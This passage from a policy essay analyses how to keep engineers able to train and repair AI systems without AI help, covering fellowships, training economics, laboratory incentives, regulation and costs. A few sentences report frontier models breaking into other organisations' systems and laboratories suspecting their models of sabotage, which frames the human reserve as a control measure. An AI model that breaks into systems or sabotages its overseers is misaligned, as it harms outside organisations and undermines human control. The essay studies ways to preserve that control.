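The United States is reducing the number of students it funds this way. The fellowship budget fell from $433 million in 2025 to $285 million in 2026, and the White House requested $246.5 million for 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). If all the money went to fellows at the current rates, it could support about 8,200 at once in 2025, 5,400 in 2026 and 4,700 in 2027. Zhang reports the request as a 43% cut relative to 2025, but most of that reduction was already made in 2026, with Congress's agreement. Only a minority of these students work on machine learning, but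 fewer of them starting doctorates in 2026 would mean fewer potential independent evaluators in 2031.

### Where the graduates go

Stanford's AI Index reported that about 71% of people who earned AI doctorates from North American universities in 2022 took jobs in industry and 20% in academia. If NSF's fellows joined industry at the same rate, the public would pay nearly $700,000 for each fellow who ended up outside it.

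This figure overstates the problem in one respect, since most companies aren't frontier laboratories. An engineer who trains small models for a hospital supplier is independent of Anthropic and could be useful in an emergency. A graduate who joins a frontier laboratory may also improve supervision there, if they kept their unassisted skills. But outside checking depends on the minority who don't join one, which may not include the graduates who are best at running large jobs, because the laboratories want them too.

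More doctorates won't solve this unless graduates can find jobs outside the laboratories. Otherwise, fellowships in effect subsidize the laboratories' recruitment. Expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Fist and colleagues recommend, would create jobs for some graduates. Universities could also hire more of them as research engineers to maintain machines and training code.

According to Zhang, NSF plans in its 2027 request to ask companies to help pay for fellowships in exchange for sponsored research apprenticeships. Apprentices might learn to run computing jobs at a scale no university can offer. But a student who has worked for a company and hopes to be hired by it is less well placed to examine it afterwards. Apprenticeships would therefore suit people who want to supervise AI inside a company better than people who want to check the company's claims from outside.

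### Students who let AI do the work

A student with ample funding and suitable computing hardware can still have an AI agent do all the work. The pilot makes this easier because some of its awards are credits for commercial AI models.

Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri, who study science policy at the University of Manchester, argued in 2023 that any change in how researchers work also changes what beginners learn, because people become researchers mainly by doing research as doctoral students and postdocs. Their example is statistical software, which some commentators blame for the widespread misuse of statistical tests because it lets researchers run a test without knowing how it works. They also argue that automation could weaken the case for publicly funding science, since part of what the public pays for is a supply of trained people. A funder that takes this view has reason to care how students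 produce a thesis as well as what is in it.

Evidence on what researchers do with AI is patchy. For *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 software engineering researchers in mid-2025. Many felt pressure to adopt AI. Respondents used it mostly for writing and the early stages of a project, while people still did most of the work on methods and analysis. These results are fairly reassuring, but everyone surveyed had published in a leading venue, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

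The Reddit threads that de Freitas and colleagues analysed are more recent and show heavier use for technical work. Coding was the most discussed practice, ahead of writing. A commenter complained of graduate students who say they can code but "really can only copy and paste code" without fully understanding it. A professor wrote that students weren't willing to put in any effort. These comments are evidence of what supervisors fear, but they don't establish how many students fit the description.

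Some students in the threads had set their own limits on using agents. One wrote the parts of a program that determine whether the results are correct, such as the evaluation and the loss, and had agents tidy up the rest. Others thought they should delegate only tasks they could have done and checked themselves. These are good rules for someone who already has the skill, but a first-year student has no reliable way of knowing which tasks they could have done.

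Advisers don't always urge caution about AI. One student wanted to do most of the literature reviews and programming personally to absorb the material, but the student's advisers recommended AI for faster results. An adviser whose next grant depends on publications has much the same incentive to favor speed as a manager at a laboratory. A rule that leaves everything to the adviser would therefore protect only some students.

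### Conditions on the money

A funder could require every machine-learning student it supports to pass an unassisted practical examination. Many American doctoral programmes already hold a qualifying examination in the first few years, and departments could add a half-day test in which the student repairs a small training job. A second test near the end of the degree would show whether the skill had lasted. A commenter in one thread reported that their university now requires an oral examination at the end of the degree, partly because people were using AI to write theses and interpret findings. An oral examination is a good test of whether students understand their own work, but a student who can explain a training run fluently may still be unable to fix it.

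Students with disabilities would need a fair alternative. De Freitas and colleagues found a few students who used AI because of dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and suggest that oral examinations may need accommodations. An examiner could offer more time, a quiet room, written questions or text-to-speech software, none of which would solve the exam problem for the student. A student who normally thinks by typing to a chatbot would be a harder case. The university might let that student talk the problem through with a person who knows nothing about machine learning.

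To give students practice before the examination, the funder could pay each one to reproduce a published training result without AI assistance, with the same allowance of computing time as the drill, and to publish what went wrong. Open training projects such as OLMo and Marin would suit this well. Three extra months of funding would cost $13,250 and the computing time $3,400, together adding about a tenth to the $159,000 fellowship. Without the extra months, students would have to take time from research that counts towards a job, and many would do the replication hastily and carelessly.

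A service period is the only one of these conditions that affects where graduates work. NSF's cybersecurity scholarships already require holders to work for the government for a period after they graduate. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards under an expanded version that covers AI as well as cybersecurity. It prepares students to use AI in cyber defence and to build secure AI systems, so it is a precedent for the service condition but not for unassisted training. The White House has proposed cutting the original programme from $60 million to $21.7 million in 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools.

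A service condition that graduates can escape by repaying the money would not hold the people companies most want to hire. A company that makes multimillion-dollar offers could easily repay $159,000 on a recruit's behalf. Forbidding repayment would hold graduates for longer but discourage good students from applying. The condition also depends on the government having jobs to offer, and the federal hiring freeze of 2025 left some holders of cybersecurity scholarships struggling to find government work. It would be fairer to cancel the obligation if the government made no suitable offer within, say, six months.

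### Objections from universities and students

Academics could reasonably object that a government should not tell researchers which tools to use. A ban on AI throughout a funded thesis would be seriously intrusive and impossible to enforce, and it would make the research slower and probably worse. The objection is much weaker against an examination or a replication exercise, because these are part of the student's training and don't restrict how the thesis is done. Funders already attach conditions to their support, as the NAIRR pilot does by requiring researchers to make their results openly available. To limit political influence, the department could set the examination and choose an examiner from another university, while the funder checked only that it took place.

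Students have a more practical objection: they need jobs. One Reddit commenter warned that "you will be out of the game" without AI to boost productivity, and a laboratory that hires people to direct agents may not care whether they can work unassisted. But three months of unassisted replication leaves plenty of time in a five-year doctorate to learn to use agents well. Students who passed both examinations would also have evidence that they can work without AI, which employers can no longer infer from publications or public code.

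The students would still be at a disadvantage if the condition applied only to them. If one funder imposes it and another doesn't, the first funder's students will tend to publish a little less, and some of the strongest applicants will choose the other funder. A national funder could reduce this disadvantage by applying the same requirement to all its doctoral students in machine learning, but it couldn't do much about students funded by companies or foreign governments.

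A funder could start with 200 student volunteers, choose 100 of them by lottery to receive the extra three months and the computing time, and give all 200 the same unassisted test at the start and two years later. At about $17,000 a student, the replication work would cost $1.7 million, plus the cost of the tests. If the students who did the work were no better than the others at finding and repairing faults, the funder could drop the condition before imposing it on anyone. If they were clearly better, the funder would have a much stronger answer to a university that objected.

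## Whether competing laboratories would keep such a workforce

A laboratory that trained people to work without AI while its rivals did not would alone pay for the reserved places, rotations and drills. Its rivals could hire the people it had trained, or release their next model sooner. Anthropic (2026), a policy paper on jobs, argues that a firm that slows down alone cedes the market. How far that applies to an unassisted reserve depends on whether the laboratory that pays for the reserve also gets most of the benefit.

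### Why an employer may not pay for training

General training raises a worker's value both to the employer that provides it and to other employers. The economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital*, from the 1960s, explains why employers might refuse to pay for it. The paper starts from a competitive market in which employers pay workers exactly the value of what they produce. Training lowers output or raises spending now, so the employer profits only if it earns enough from the worker later. Suppose an engineer produces 100 a year, and a year's training costs 60 and raises her output to 150 afterward. If every rival can use the new skill, her employer must pay her 150 to keep her and never recovers the 60. It will train her only if she covers the cost herself by accepting a wage of 40 during the training year.

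Professional firms got round this poaching problem by billing clients for trainees' work, as the economist Luis Garicano describes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could bill a new associate's contract review at $400–600 an hour, which covered the cost of training while it was under way. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income, and a rival can still hire the associate afterwards. Garicano also quotes Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called pay packages of $100 million over four years "actually pretty cheap" for the value they created. A laboratory that agrees has little reason to spend years training its own experts while other organisations still train them.

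Some direct evidence of poaching comes from software engineering. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were then more likely to hire them away.

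Yet companies do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, survey theories of why and conclude that it happens when labour markets are imperfect. The key condition, which they develop in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, is that pay rises less than productivity as workers gain skill. Suppose the engineer's pay rises only to 125, because changing jobs is hard or because rivals can't tell how good she is. Her employer then keeps 25 a year and recovers the 60 in less than three years.

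Unassisted skill fits this second account rather well. Rivals can't easily see it, because published code no longer reveals what a person can do alone, and they may not want it. Spending 300 hours working without AI is unlikely to earn an engineer a large offer. A public certificate would weaken this protection against poaching, because engineers could show other employers that they had passed an unassisted examination. Beginners are easier to poach in any case, because a preceptorship also teaches them how a frontier laboratory trains its models, and rivals pay a great deal for that knowledge.

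### How AI changes the apprentice's bargain

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models a senior who trains a junior in return for cheap labour. As Kim (2026) explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, Garicano and Rayo assume that the junior can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore teaches slowly and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. In the model, AI makes the simplest work worthless, so a junior is useful only after learning to do better than AI alone. AI also makes a fully trained person more productive, so there is more worth learning.

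The outcome depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which Garicano and Rayo define as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter.

A simplified calculation, which assumes that juniors earn nothing during training, shows where *e* comes from. Let *X* be the yearly output of a trained expert, *T* the length of training in years and *r* the yearly rate at which people discount the future. A junior can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. To prevent this, the senior must hold back enough knowledge that finishing is always worth at least as much as leaving. With *t* years gone, the junior can therefore produce at most *X*e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)). Adding up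 that output over the whole training period, discounted to the start, gives the senior's gain:

*T* × *X* × e^(−*rT*)

This is greatest when *T* is 1/*r*, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%. The junior then starts at *X*/e, about 37% of an expert's output. If AI alone can produce less than that, it doesn't affect this. If it can produce more, the junior has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn. The table shows what happens as AI improves while the expert's output stays the same.

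| Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training, compared with the best length for the senior | Senior's gain, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% |
| 1.2 | 18% | 41% |

Falling slightly below the threshold does little harm, but training collapses when a senior no longer gains enough from a junior to cover the cost of taking one on. Garicano (2025) therefore warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk is greatest where onboarding is expensive. Onboarding is probably expensive at a frontier laboratory, where newcomers have to learn private systems from engineers whose time is very valuable.

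To find out which side of the threshold it is on, a laboratory would have to compare its experts' output when they use AI with the output of AI alone. AI is catching up on well-specified tasks, such as the supervision project in which Claude's agents did far better than two researchers. But Jack Clark's remark that intuition now earns higher returns suggests that experts are becoming more productive too. Even if experts using AI produced much more than AI alone, that would not guarantee that they could work without it, because the expert in the model works with AI.

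### Learning from weaker teachers

Ide models a whole economy instead of a single pair. People spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each working expert needs *N* routine tasks done. Machines can do *I* of them, and the expert hires *N* − *I* novices for the rest. Novices end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. They would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings, and lenders can't repossess know-how if a borrower fails to repay. Since wages can't fall below zero, novices can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

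When machines take over more tasks, output rises immediately. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices work for weaker experts instead and learn less. Later generations therefore improve more slowly, even if every novice still has a job. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^*θ* per generation, where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional skill is more common. Ide illustrates part of the model with *N* = 2.7, *I* = 1 and *θ* = 0.5, which gives growth of 30%. If machines took over another 0.3 of a task, the same formula would give growth of 18%.

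The effect reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but there is little direct evidence that novices are moving to weaker teachers. The model still shows how employment figures can mislead. If the laboratories employ many of the best people in machine learning, hiring fewer novices there could slow the spread of know-how even if every rejected graduate found work elsewhere. The assumption that novices can't pay for training is less convincing for laboratories, which could pay beginners less in return for better training without reducing them to poverty.

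### Losses that no employer counts

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the senior and junior take account of everything at stake between them, so a government has no obvious reason to interfere. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that many small firms hire from the same pool of workers. Workers learn from whatever tasks the firms leave to them, and no single firm considers how its own automation affects the pool. If learning on the job is important enough, the same economy can settle at either a high or a low level of learning. Profits are about the same at both levels, so firms have little reason to prefer the high one, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from the low one. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize the creation of new ones at the same rate.

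Frontier laboratories are few and large. If only a handful of companies train people to run jobs on tens of thousands of processors, each will notice when it has trained too few. A laboratory therefore has more reason to train people than a firm in the model does, although it would still prefer its rivals to do the training.

Training also adds to what people know collectively. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider people whose effort on their own problems also adds a little to a shared stock of knowledge. Good advice from an AI agent makes that effort less worthwhile. If people readily reduce their effort and the advice is accurate enough, the stock eventually disappears, even though each person was right to take the advice. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a drastic remedy, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed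 by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A laboratory seems unlikely to cap the accuracy of its own agents while a competitor sells better ones.

Better sharing of human knowledge makes collapse less likely in the model, and would be much easier to accept. Kallel (2026) also prefers it in a critique of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, but this decline doesn't show that people know less.

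The assumption that new knowledge comes from human effort is becoming doubtful in machine learning, because AI agents can run training experiments themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues also try a version of their model in which AI generates some knowledge, and the shared stock of knowledge then shrinks but does not disappear. The field could therefore keep advancing while the people in it understood less and less of what the agents had found. Laboratories can do little to prevent this by sharing what their engineers learn, since they keep most of it secret.

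### Two laboratories and a reserve

A hypothetical example shows how two laboratories could each refuse to keep a reserve that would benefit both. A reserve costs its owner 3 and gives each laboratory a benefit of 2. The rival benefits because it can later hire some of the trained people, and because an accident at one laboratory could bring restrictions on both. The table shows one laboratory's net gain.

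| The laboratory's choice | If the rival keeps a reserve | If the rival keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a reserve | 1 | −1 |
| Keep none | 2 | 0 |
| Keep none and pay a charge of 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Without a charge on laboratories that keep no reserve, each laboratory does better by not keeping one, whatever its rival does. Both therefore gain nothing, although each would gain 1 if both kept a reserve. A charge of 1.5 makes keeping a reserve the better choice for each laboratory, whatever the other does. Any charge above 1 would have the same effect, and neither laboratory would have to pay it if both kept a reserve.

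The result depends on how the benefit is divided. Suppose a reserve still produces a total benefit of 4, but 3.5 goes to its owner and only 0.5 to the rival. After the cost of 3, the owner gains 0.5 from its own reserve even if the rival has none, so both laboratories keep one without any charge. In general, a laboratory will pay for a reserve if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, which here is three quarters of the total benefit.

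Real laboratories make this decision every year, which could also help. Each could keep its reserve for as long as the other did and drop it if the other stopped. A laboratory that cheated would get 2 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 every year. It would do better to keep its reserve if it values next year's gain at more than half of this year's. A laboratory that expects the race to be over in a year might value later gains far less. Each laboratory would also need to see whether the other still had a reserve.

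### Benefits that stay with the owner

A laboratory probably captures a larger share of the benefit from a team that can restart the laboratory's systems than from any other team it might keep. Much of what this team knows concerns private code and one particular cluster, so it's of limited use to a competitor. For the same reason, a laboratory can't simply hire a rival's restart team when it needs one.

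Another private benefit of such a workforce is insurance against losing the use of AI. When a laboratory's coding agent fails for a day, the laboratory bears the loss itself. A weaker model will often be cheaper insurance against an outage, but it is less reassuring when the laboratory suspects its models of sabotage. OpenAI had to restrict its own models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, so its managers have already faced such a situation. After an incident like that, a laboratory might well decide to keep a few dozen people in practice without any outside pressure.

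High revenues make a reserve easier to afford but don't give a laboratory a reason to want one. In the example, a rich laboratory still does better if its rival pays for the reserve. Wealth does make acting alone less dangerous. If the only laboratory with a reserve loses a tiny amount compared with its revenue, it won't fall behind, and its leaders can keep the reserve because they think it is right. A restart team of 25 people is that small a loss for a company with thousands of technical staff. A fifth of each year's technical hires is a much bigger commitment.

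A reserve could also improve a laboratory's standing with regulators. If reserve staff restored a training run without AI while an inspector watched, the regulator would have better evidence of their ability than a written promise, and might approve the laboratory's next plan faster. The laboratory would benefit only if the regulator asked for such evidence and treated laboratories that provided it more favorably than others.

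Competition is therefore likely to do the most damage to positions for beginners, because other companies can hire them away once they are trained, and less to small restart teams. It gives laboratories no reason to train independent evaluators. A laboratory may even prefer its evaluators to be few and inexperienced, although one with little to hide would benefit from credible outside approval.

### What laboratories have already accepted

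In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

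As reported, neither set of commitments has a requirement for staff competence, so a company could satisfy both with engineers who had not worked without AI for years. But the commitments do provide people who could check a reserve. An embedded evaluator could watch a drill, and an external auditor could ask for its results, so the laboratory would not have to give anyone new access to its systems.

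The evaluator pledge is modest evidence that a laboratory will sometimes act first and that a rival may follow. But hosting evaluators costs little compared with maintaining a large reserve. Both companies were also under intense public scrutiny after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which made refusing unusually awkward. A promise to hire and train more beginners would cost more, and would attract less attention if a company dropped it.

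### Ways to bind rivals

No laboratory or government has adopted any of the arrangements below for an unassisted reserve, so the table describes how each might work.

| Arrangement | Requirement | Consequence of failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge | Laboratories promise the same minimum reserve | Bad publicity, and rivals may drop theirs | A laboratory can withdraw when competition intensifies |
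| Audit standard | An outside auditor checks the reserve every year against a published definition | An adverse report to the board, insurers or customers | The company may choose and pay its own auditor |
| Condition in a safety case | A laboratory that claims it could manage without its AI must prove it in a drill | It can't rely on that claim to justify training or releasing a model | It may rely on a different safeguard instead |
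| Licence rule | Only laboratories with a working reserve may train or sell the most capable models | A fine, or suspension of the licence | It needs legislation and competent examiners |
| Treaty term | Governments impose the same minimum on their own laboratories and admit inspectors | Diplomatic pressure, or loss of access to a market | It is slow to negotiate, and inspectors would see secret systems |

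A requirement about restart teams seems to fit most naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a laboratory argues that it could cope with shutting down a suspect model, a reviewer can reasonably ask who would do the model's work and whether they have practised. The reviewer wouldn't need a general theory of how much unassisted skill the world needs, and a laboratory that doesn't depend on its agents would have little to prove. But the requirement would not help beginners, because a company could satisfy a reviewer for years with the experts it already has.

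Protecting the supply of beginners probably requires a licence rule or some other legal duty, because the benefit is spread so widely. A licence could set a minimum number of trained people and let the laboratory decide how to train them. This would avoid some of the problems of hiring quotas, but a laboratory could meet the minimum by hiring people trained elsewhere. The rule would have to count only people the laboratory had trained itself, or charge laboratories that hire trained people but train none.

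Pledges and audit standards are easier to start with than a treaty. An audit standard helps a pledge last, because laboratories can see whether their rivals are keeping it. A treaty makes sense mainly when the competitors are in different countries and a national rule has already worked. Shipping provides a precedent for an international agreement on competence. A 1978 convention sets minimum standards for training and certifying seafarers, and ports can check the certificates of foreign crews. Governments would find it harder to agree on a test for engineers whose work is secret and changes every month.

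### Verification and leaving the country

A roster is weak evidence that a laboratory has kept such a workforce, because the laboratory might list engineers who haven't practised or use its best engineers in every drill. An auditor could draw names at random from the roster a day before a drill, choose the fault, and watch the team repair it without AI. The auditor would need to understand the repair, so a shortage of independent experts would weaken verification as well as the other work those experts do.

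Penalties have to be large enough to make up for undetected failures. If auditors catch only half of the laboratories that lack a reserve, a charge of 1.5 is no longer enough, because it averages 0.75 and a laboratory saves 1 by not having a reserve. The charge would have to be more than 2. Making drills harder to fake might be cheaper and fairer than raising the penalty, especially since a good team can fail a drill by bad luck.

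A rule in one country would also let foreign rivals benefit without contributing. In the example, a charge on only one laboratory would make it keep a reserve and lose 1, while its unregulated rival gained 2. The regulated laboratory would want to move abroad if moving cost less than 1. In practice, moving thousands of staff and finding new data centres would cost far more than keeping a small reserve, so a threat to leave over a restart team would not be credible. A threat to leave over many expensive rules at once would be more credible. A laboratory could also keep its headquarters in place and put new training clusters abroad.

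A government with a large market could reduce this problem by applying the rule to every company that sells frontier models there, wherever it trains them. Foreign companies would then face the same charge, provided they let inspectors in. The rule still wouldn't cover a company that lets anyone download its models for free, or one that uses its best models only internally.

### Antitrust limits on agreements about hiring

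The simplest way for laboratories to stop poaching would be to agree not to hire one another's trainees, but in the United States that would probably be illegal. In 2010 the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. Good intentions would be a weak defence, because a no-poaching agreement holds down the pay of the trainees it is supposed to help. Laboratories would run the same risk if they jointly fixed trainees' salaries or decided together how many people to hire.

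A laboratory has more freedom when it acts alone. Kim mentions that employers could require apprentices to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training. But California, where several of the laboratories are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A laboratory there would do better to reward people for staying, for instance with shares they receive over several years, which costs money but leaves them free to go.

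Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share the costs and benefits of training through an industry consortium. If the two laboratories in the example paid for one reserve together, each would spend 1.5, receive 2 and gain 0.5. Each would gain less than if both kept their own reserves, but more than if there were none. A shared school could teach people to train small models and find faults without AI, though it couldn't teach any member's private systems. Members would have to avoid using it to exchange information about pay or hiring plans, so an independent body should run it and admit any qualified company.

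An agreement that every laboratory will pass the same drill carries less legal risk than one about hiring, since each could still recruit whomever it liked. However, an agreement that all engineers will work without AI for 5% of their hours might look like a joint limit on output. Laboratories could reduce the risk by consulting the competition authorities in advance, or by having a government set the requirement. Congress has shielded a shared training system from antitrust claims before. It passed a law in 2004 to protect the national programme that matches medical graduates to hospital training posts, after a group of doctors brought an antitrust suit over it.

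## What an unassisted reserve would cost, and who could pay

A licence rule or an audit standard would have to specify how many trained people are enough, and most of the cost depends on that number. *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes the closest published idea, a "Strategic Human Capacity Reserve" meant to help societies keep power over critical systems as AI advances. That goal is much broader than building and repairing models, and the paper leaves the policy for further study. The sizes and costs below are therefore illustrations, based on published figures where these exist.

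### How many people must be in training

Suppose a country wants a reserve of 500 people who stay for eight years on average, and trains them on a four-year course that 70% of entrants finish.

500 ÷ 8 ≈ 63 people leave each year

63 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 90 people must enter training each year

90 × 4 = 360 people are in training at once

The last figure is a maximum, because people who drop out don't stay for four years. If dropouts leave at an even rate, about 300 people are in training at any time.

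A country that started with no members and admitted 90 trainees a year would have filled only about two thirds of a 500-member reserve after 12 years. The first trainees would take four years to finish, and some members would leave every year after that. Recruiting engineers who learned their trade before AI assistance and keeping them in practice would be much faster, but that only works while there are plenty of them.

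A headcount also reveals little about ability. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, work out how much ability an organisation needs from how well its people must detect errors when an automated checker fails. They use *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work:

*d′* = *z*(share of faults caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly rejected)

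Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. To catch 90% of faults while rejecting 5% of sound work, people need a *d′* of about 2.93. Gan and Gan measure ability by the square of *d′*, about 8.56, and subtract 0.25 for what people could do without the specialist training, which leaves 8.31.

People must start above the required level of ability if their skill fades before new trainees can help. In an example from Gan and Gan, people keep 90% of their ability each period, and new training has no effect for the first four decisions. The organisation therefore needs 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the required ability at the start. The loss rate is hypothetical, and people who check work by hand throughout the emergency would lose less because checking is practice.

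A reserve needs less ability if more false alarms are acceptable. If its members may reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the ability needed to catch 90% of faults falls from 8.31 to 4.26. A laboratory that planned to work slowly and cautiously during a shutdown could therefore manage with a less practised reserve.

### The annual bill

The reserve would have to pay for training places, members' time and computing. A training place would cost $53,000 a year at the rate NSF pays for graduate fellowships. The US government pays $160,000 a year for each doctor in training at a community "teaching health center", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025). The higher figure is probably closer to the cost of supervised training on real work.

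The budget that Fist and colleagues recommend for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives a rough guide to the cost of members' time. It is $84 million for 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person, including everything else the centre buys. Each member and trainee would also get processor time at $2 an hour, for 1,700 hours a year, which is the allowance for the longest rebuilding drill.

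In the middle case, members have ordinary jobs and spend a fifth of their time on unassisted work. The reserve would cost about $106 million a year: $57.6 million for training, $45.7 million for members' time and $2.9 million for computing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle case | Alternative | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members' time the reserve pays for | 20% | 5% | $72 million |
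| | | 100% | $289 million |
| Average stay | 8 years | 4 years | $165 million |
| | | 16 years | $77 million |
| Cost of employing a member | $457,000 | $1 million | $161 million |
| Trainees who finish | 70% | 50% | $129 million |
| Cost of a training place | $160,000 | $53,000 | $68 million |
| Price of a processor-hour | $2 | $6 | $112 million |

If training is priced like a fellowship and members give only 5% of their time, the total falls to about $33 million a year, so a reasonable range is $33 million to $289 million a year. The price of computing hardly affects the total.

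The share of members' time matters most and is also one of the least certain figures. Gan and Gan describe a rule for American nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. That is 224 or 240 hours a year, about 12% of working time. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. But the rule counts ordinary shifts, so it is only a loose guide to how much practice without AI an engineer needs.

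Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, arrives at a far higher share. In Bauer's model, skill fades at a rate *γ* when people leave the work to AI. It grows only when they are engaged and the AI fails, at a rate *φπ*, where *π* is how often the AI fails and *φ* is how much people learn from failures. To keep skill constant, people must be engaged for at least this share of the work:

*γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

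Bauer puts the share at 75% for software development, which would raise the middle case to about $232 million. The share rises as AI becomes more reliable, because people see fewer failures. This assumes that people learn only from real failures, but a laboratory could plant faults in drills to give its engineers as many failures as it wanted.

These totals exclude the output laboratories lose while members work without AI. But $106 million is a modest sum for a national government, about 0.5% of what the United States spends on nuclear weapons activities.

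### A different reserve for each purpose

A reserve of 500 people would be more than large enough for continuity but too small for supervision. If five laboratories each kept a restart team of 25, a fifth of those 125 people's time would cost about $11 million a year. The teams couldn't substitute for one another, so each laboratory would have to replace anyone who left its team.

A laboratory with 3,000 technical staff would need 300 well-practised reviewers for supervision if it wanted one for every ten staff. Five such laboratories would need 1,500. Because reviewing is already part of the job, each reviewer might need only 5% of the year for unassisted practice, which would cost each laboratory about $7 million a year.

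Outside checkers are fewer but cost much more each, because no laboratory already pays their salaries. The recommended budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more than seven times the cost of the five restart teams. But the checkers would do useful work every day, while a restart team might go years without a real emergency.

The next table compares the five proposals. The times are estimates because nobody has measured how long any of the proposals would take to produce someone who can work unassisted at a frontier laboratory.

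| Proposal | Main cost | Who bears it now | Years until it yields a capable person | What it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places and preceptorship | Seniors' time, and experienced people not hired | Employers that still take juniors | 2–5 | Unassisted skill, if juniors use AI throughout |
| Unassisted rotations | Lost output | Employers, and engineers who practise by choice | Under 1 for a rusty expert; 1–2 for a beginner | Coordination between teams |
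| Rebuilding drills | Organisers' and participants' time | Employers | None by themselves, since they mostly test existing skill | The supply of new people |
| Written records | About 5% of a team's time | Employers, plus groups that publish their methods | None by themselves | Judgement that people gain only by practice |
| Public compute and doctorates | Stipends and supervision | Taxpayers and universities | 5–6 | Knowledge of private systems |

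Drills and records are cheap enough for a laboratory to pay for from its ordinary budget. It is harder to say who would pay for training beginners and outside checkers.

### Employers, through a training levy

A training levy makes employers that don't train workers contribute to the costs of those that do. The UK has had one since 2017. Employers with a pay bill above £3 million pay 0.5% of that bill each year, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Apprentices* (2025). They can spend their contributions on approved apprenticeships. The levy raised £4.1 billion in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Apprenticeship Levy* (2026).

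Much of that money has not gone to training. FE Week's *DfE forced to finally reveal true amount of apprenticeship funding* (2022) reported that over £2 billion, or 23% of the English apprenticeship budget, went back to the Treasury unspent between 2017 and 2021. Spending later caught up with the budget, and FE Week found that no apprenticeship money went back in 2024–25. But the Treasury sets the budget separately from what the levy raises and keeps the difference. Camden's *DWP swerved apprenticeship overspend with mid-year cash boost* (2026) estimates that the Treasury will keep about £700 million in 2026–27 and £1.14 billion two years later.

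The levy also appears to have paid for training that employers would have provided anyway. According to *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), a government factsheet, employers used some apprenticeships mainly for the professional development of established staff aged 25 and over. The government is withdrawing funding from 16 of them, including courses for team leaders and operations managers. Camden reports that the number of people aged 16 to 24 who started an apprenticeship fell by around 40% over the past decade. These facts suggest that many employers used the levy to recover the cost of courses for existing staff, though they don't establish how much of the training would have happened without it.

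Since August 2026, employers have had 12 months instead of 24 to spend new levy contributions, and the government has stopped adding 10% to them. Once the money runs out, employers pay 25% of the cost of new apprentices aged 25 and over, up from 5%. One critic told FE Week that the shorter deadline could leave more of the levy unspent, because many large employers need over a year to set up a programme.

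The reforms do little for machine learning. *Apprenticeship levy unchanged*, from the accountancy body ACCA, reports that since January 2026 the state has funded master's-level apprenticeships mainly for people aged 16 to 21. Few people that age are ready for advanced training in machine learning. The new short AI courses are for leaders who adopt or buy AI. It therefore still seems fair to complain, as the Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) does, that the levy gives employers no incentive to invest in industries crucial to growth.

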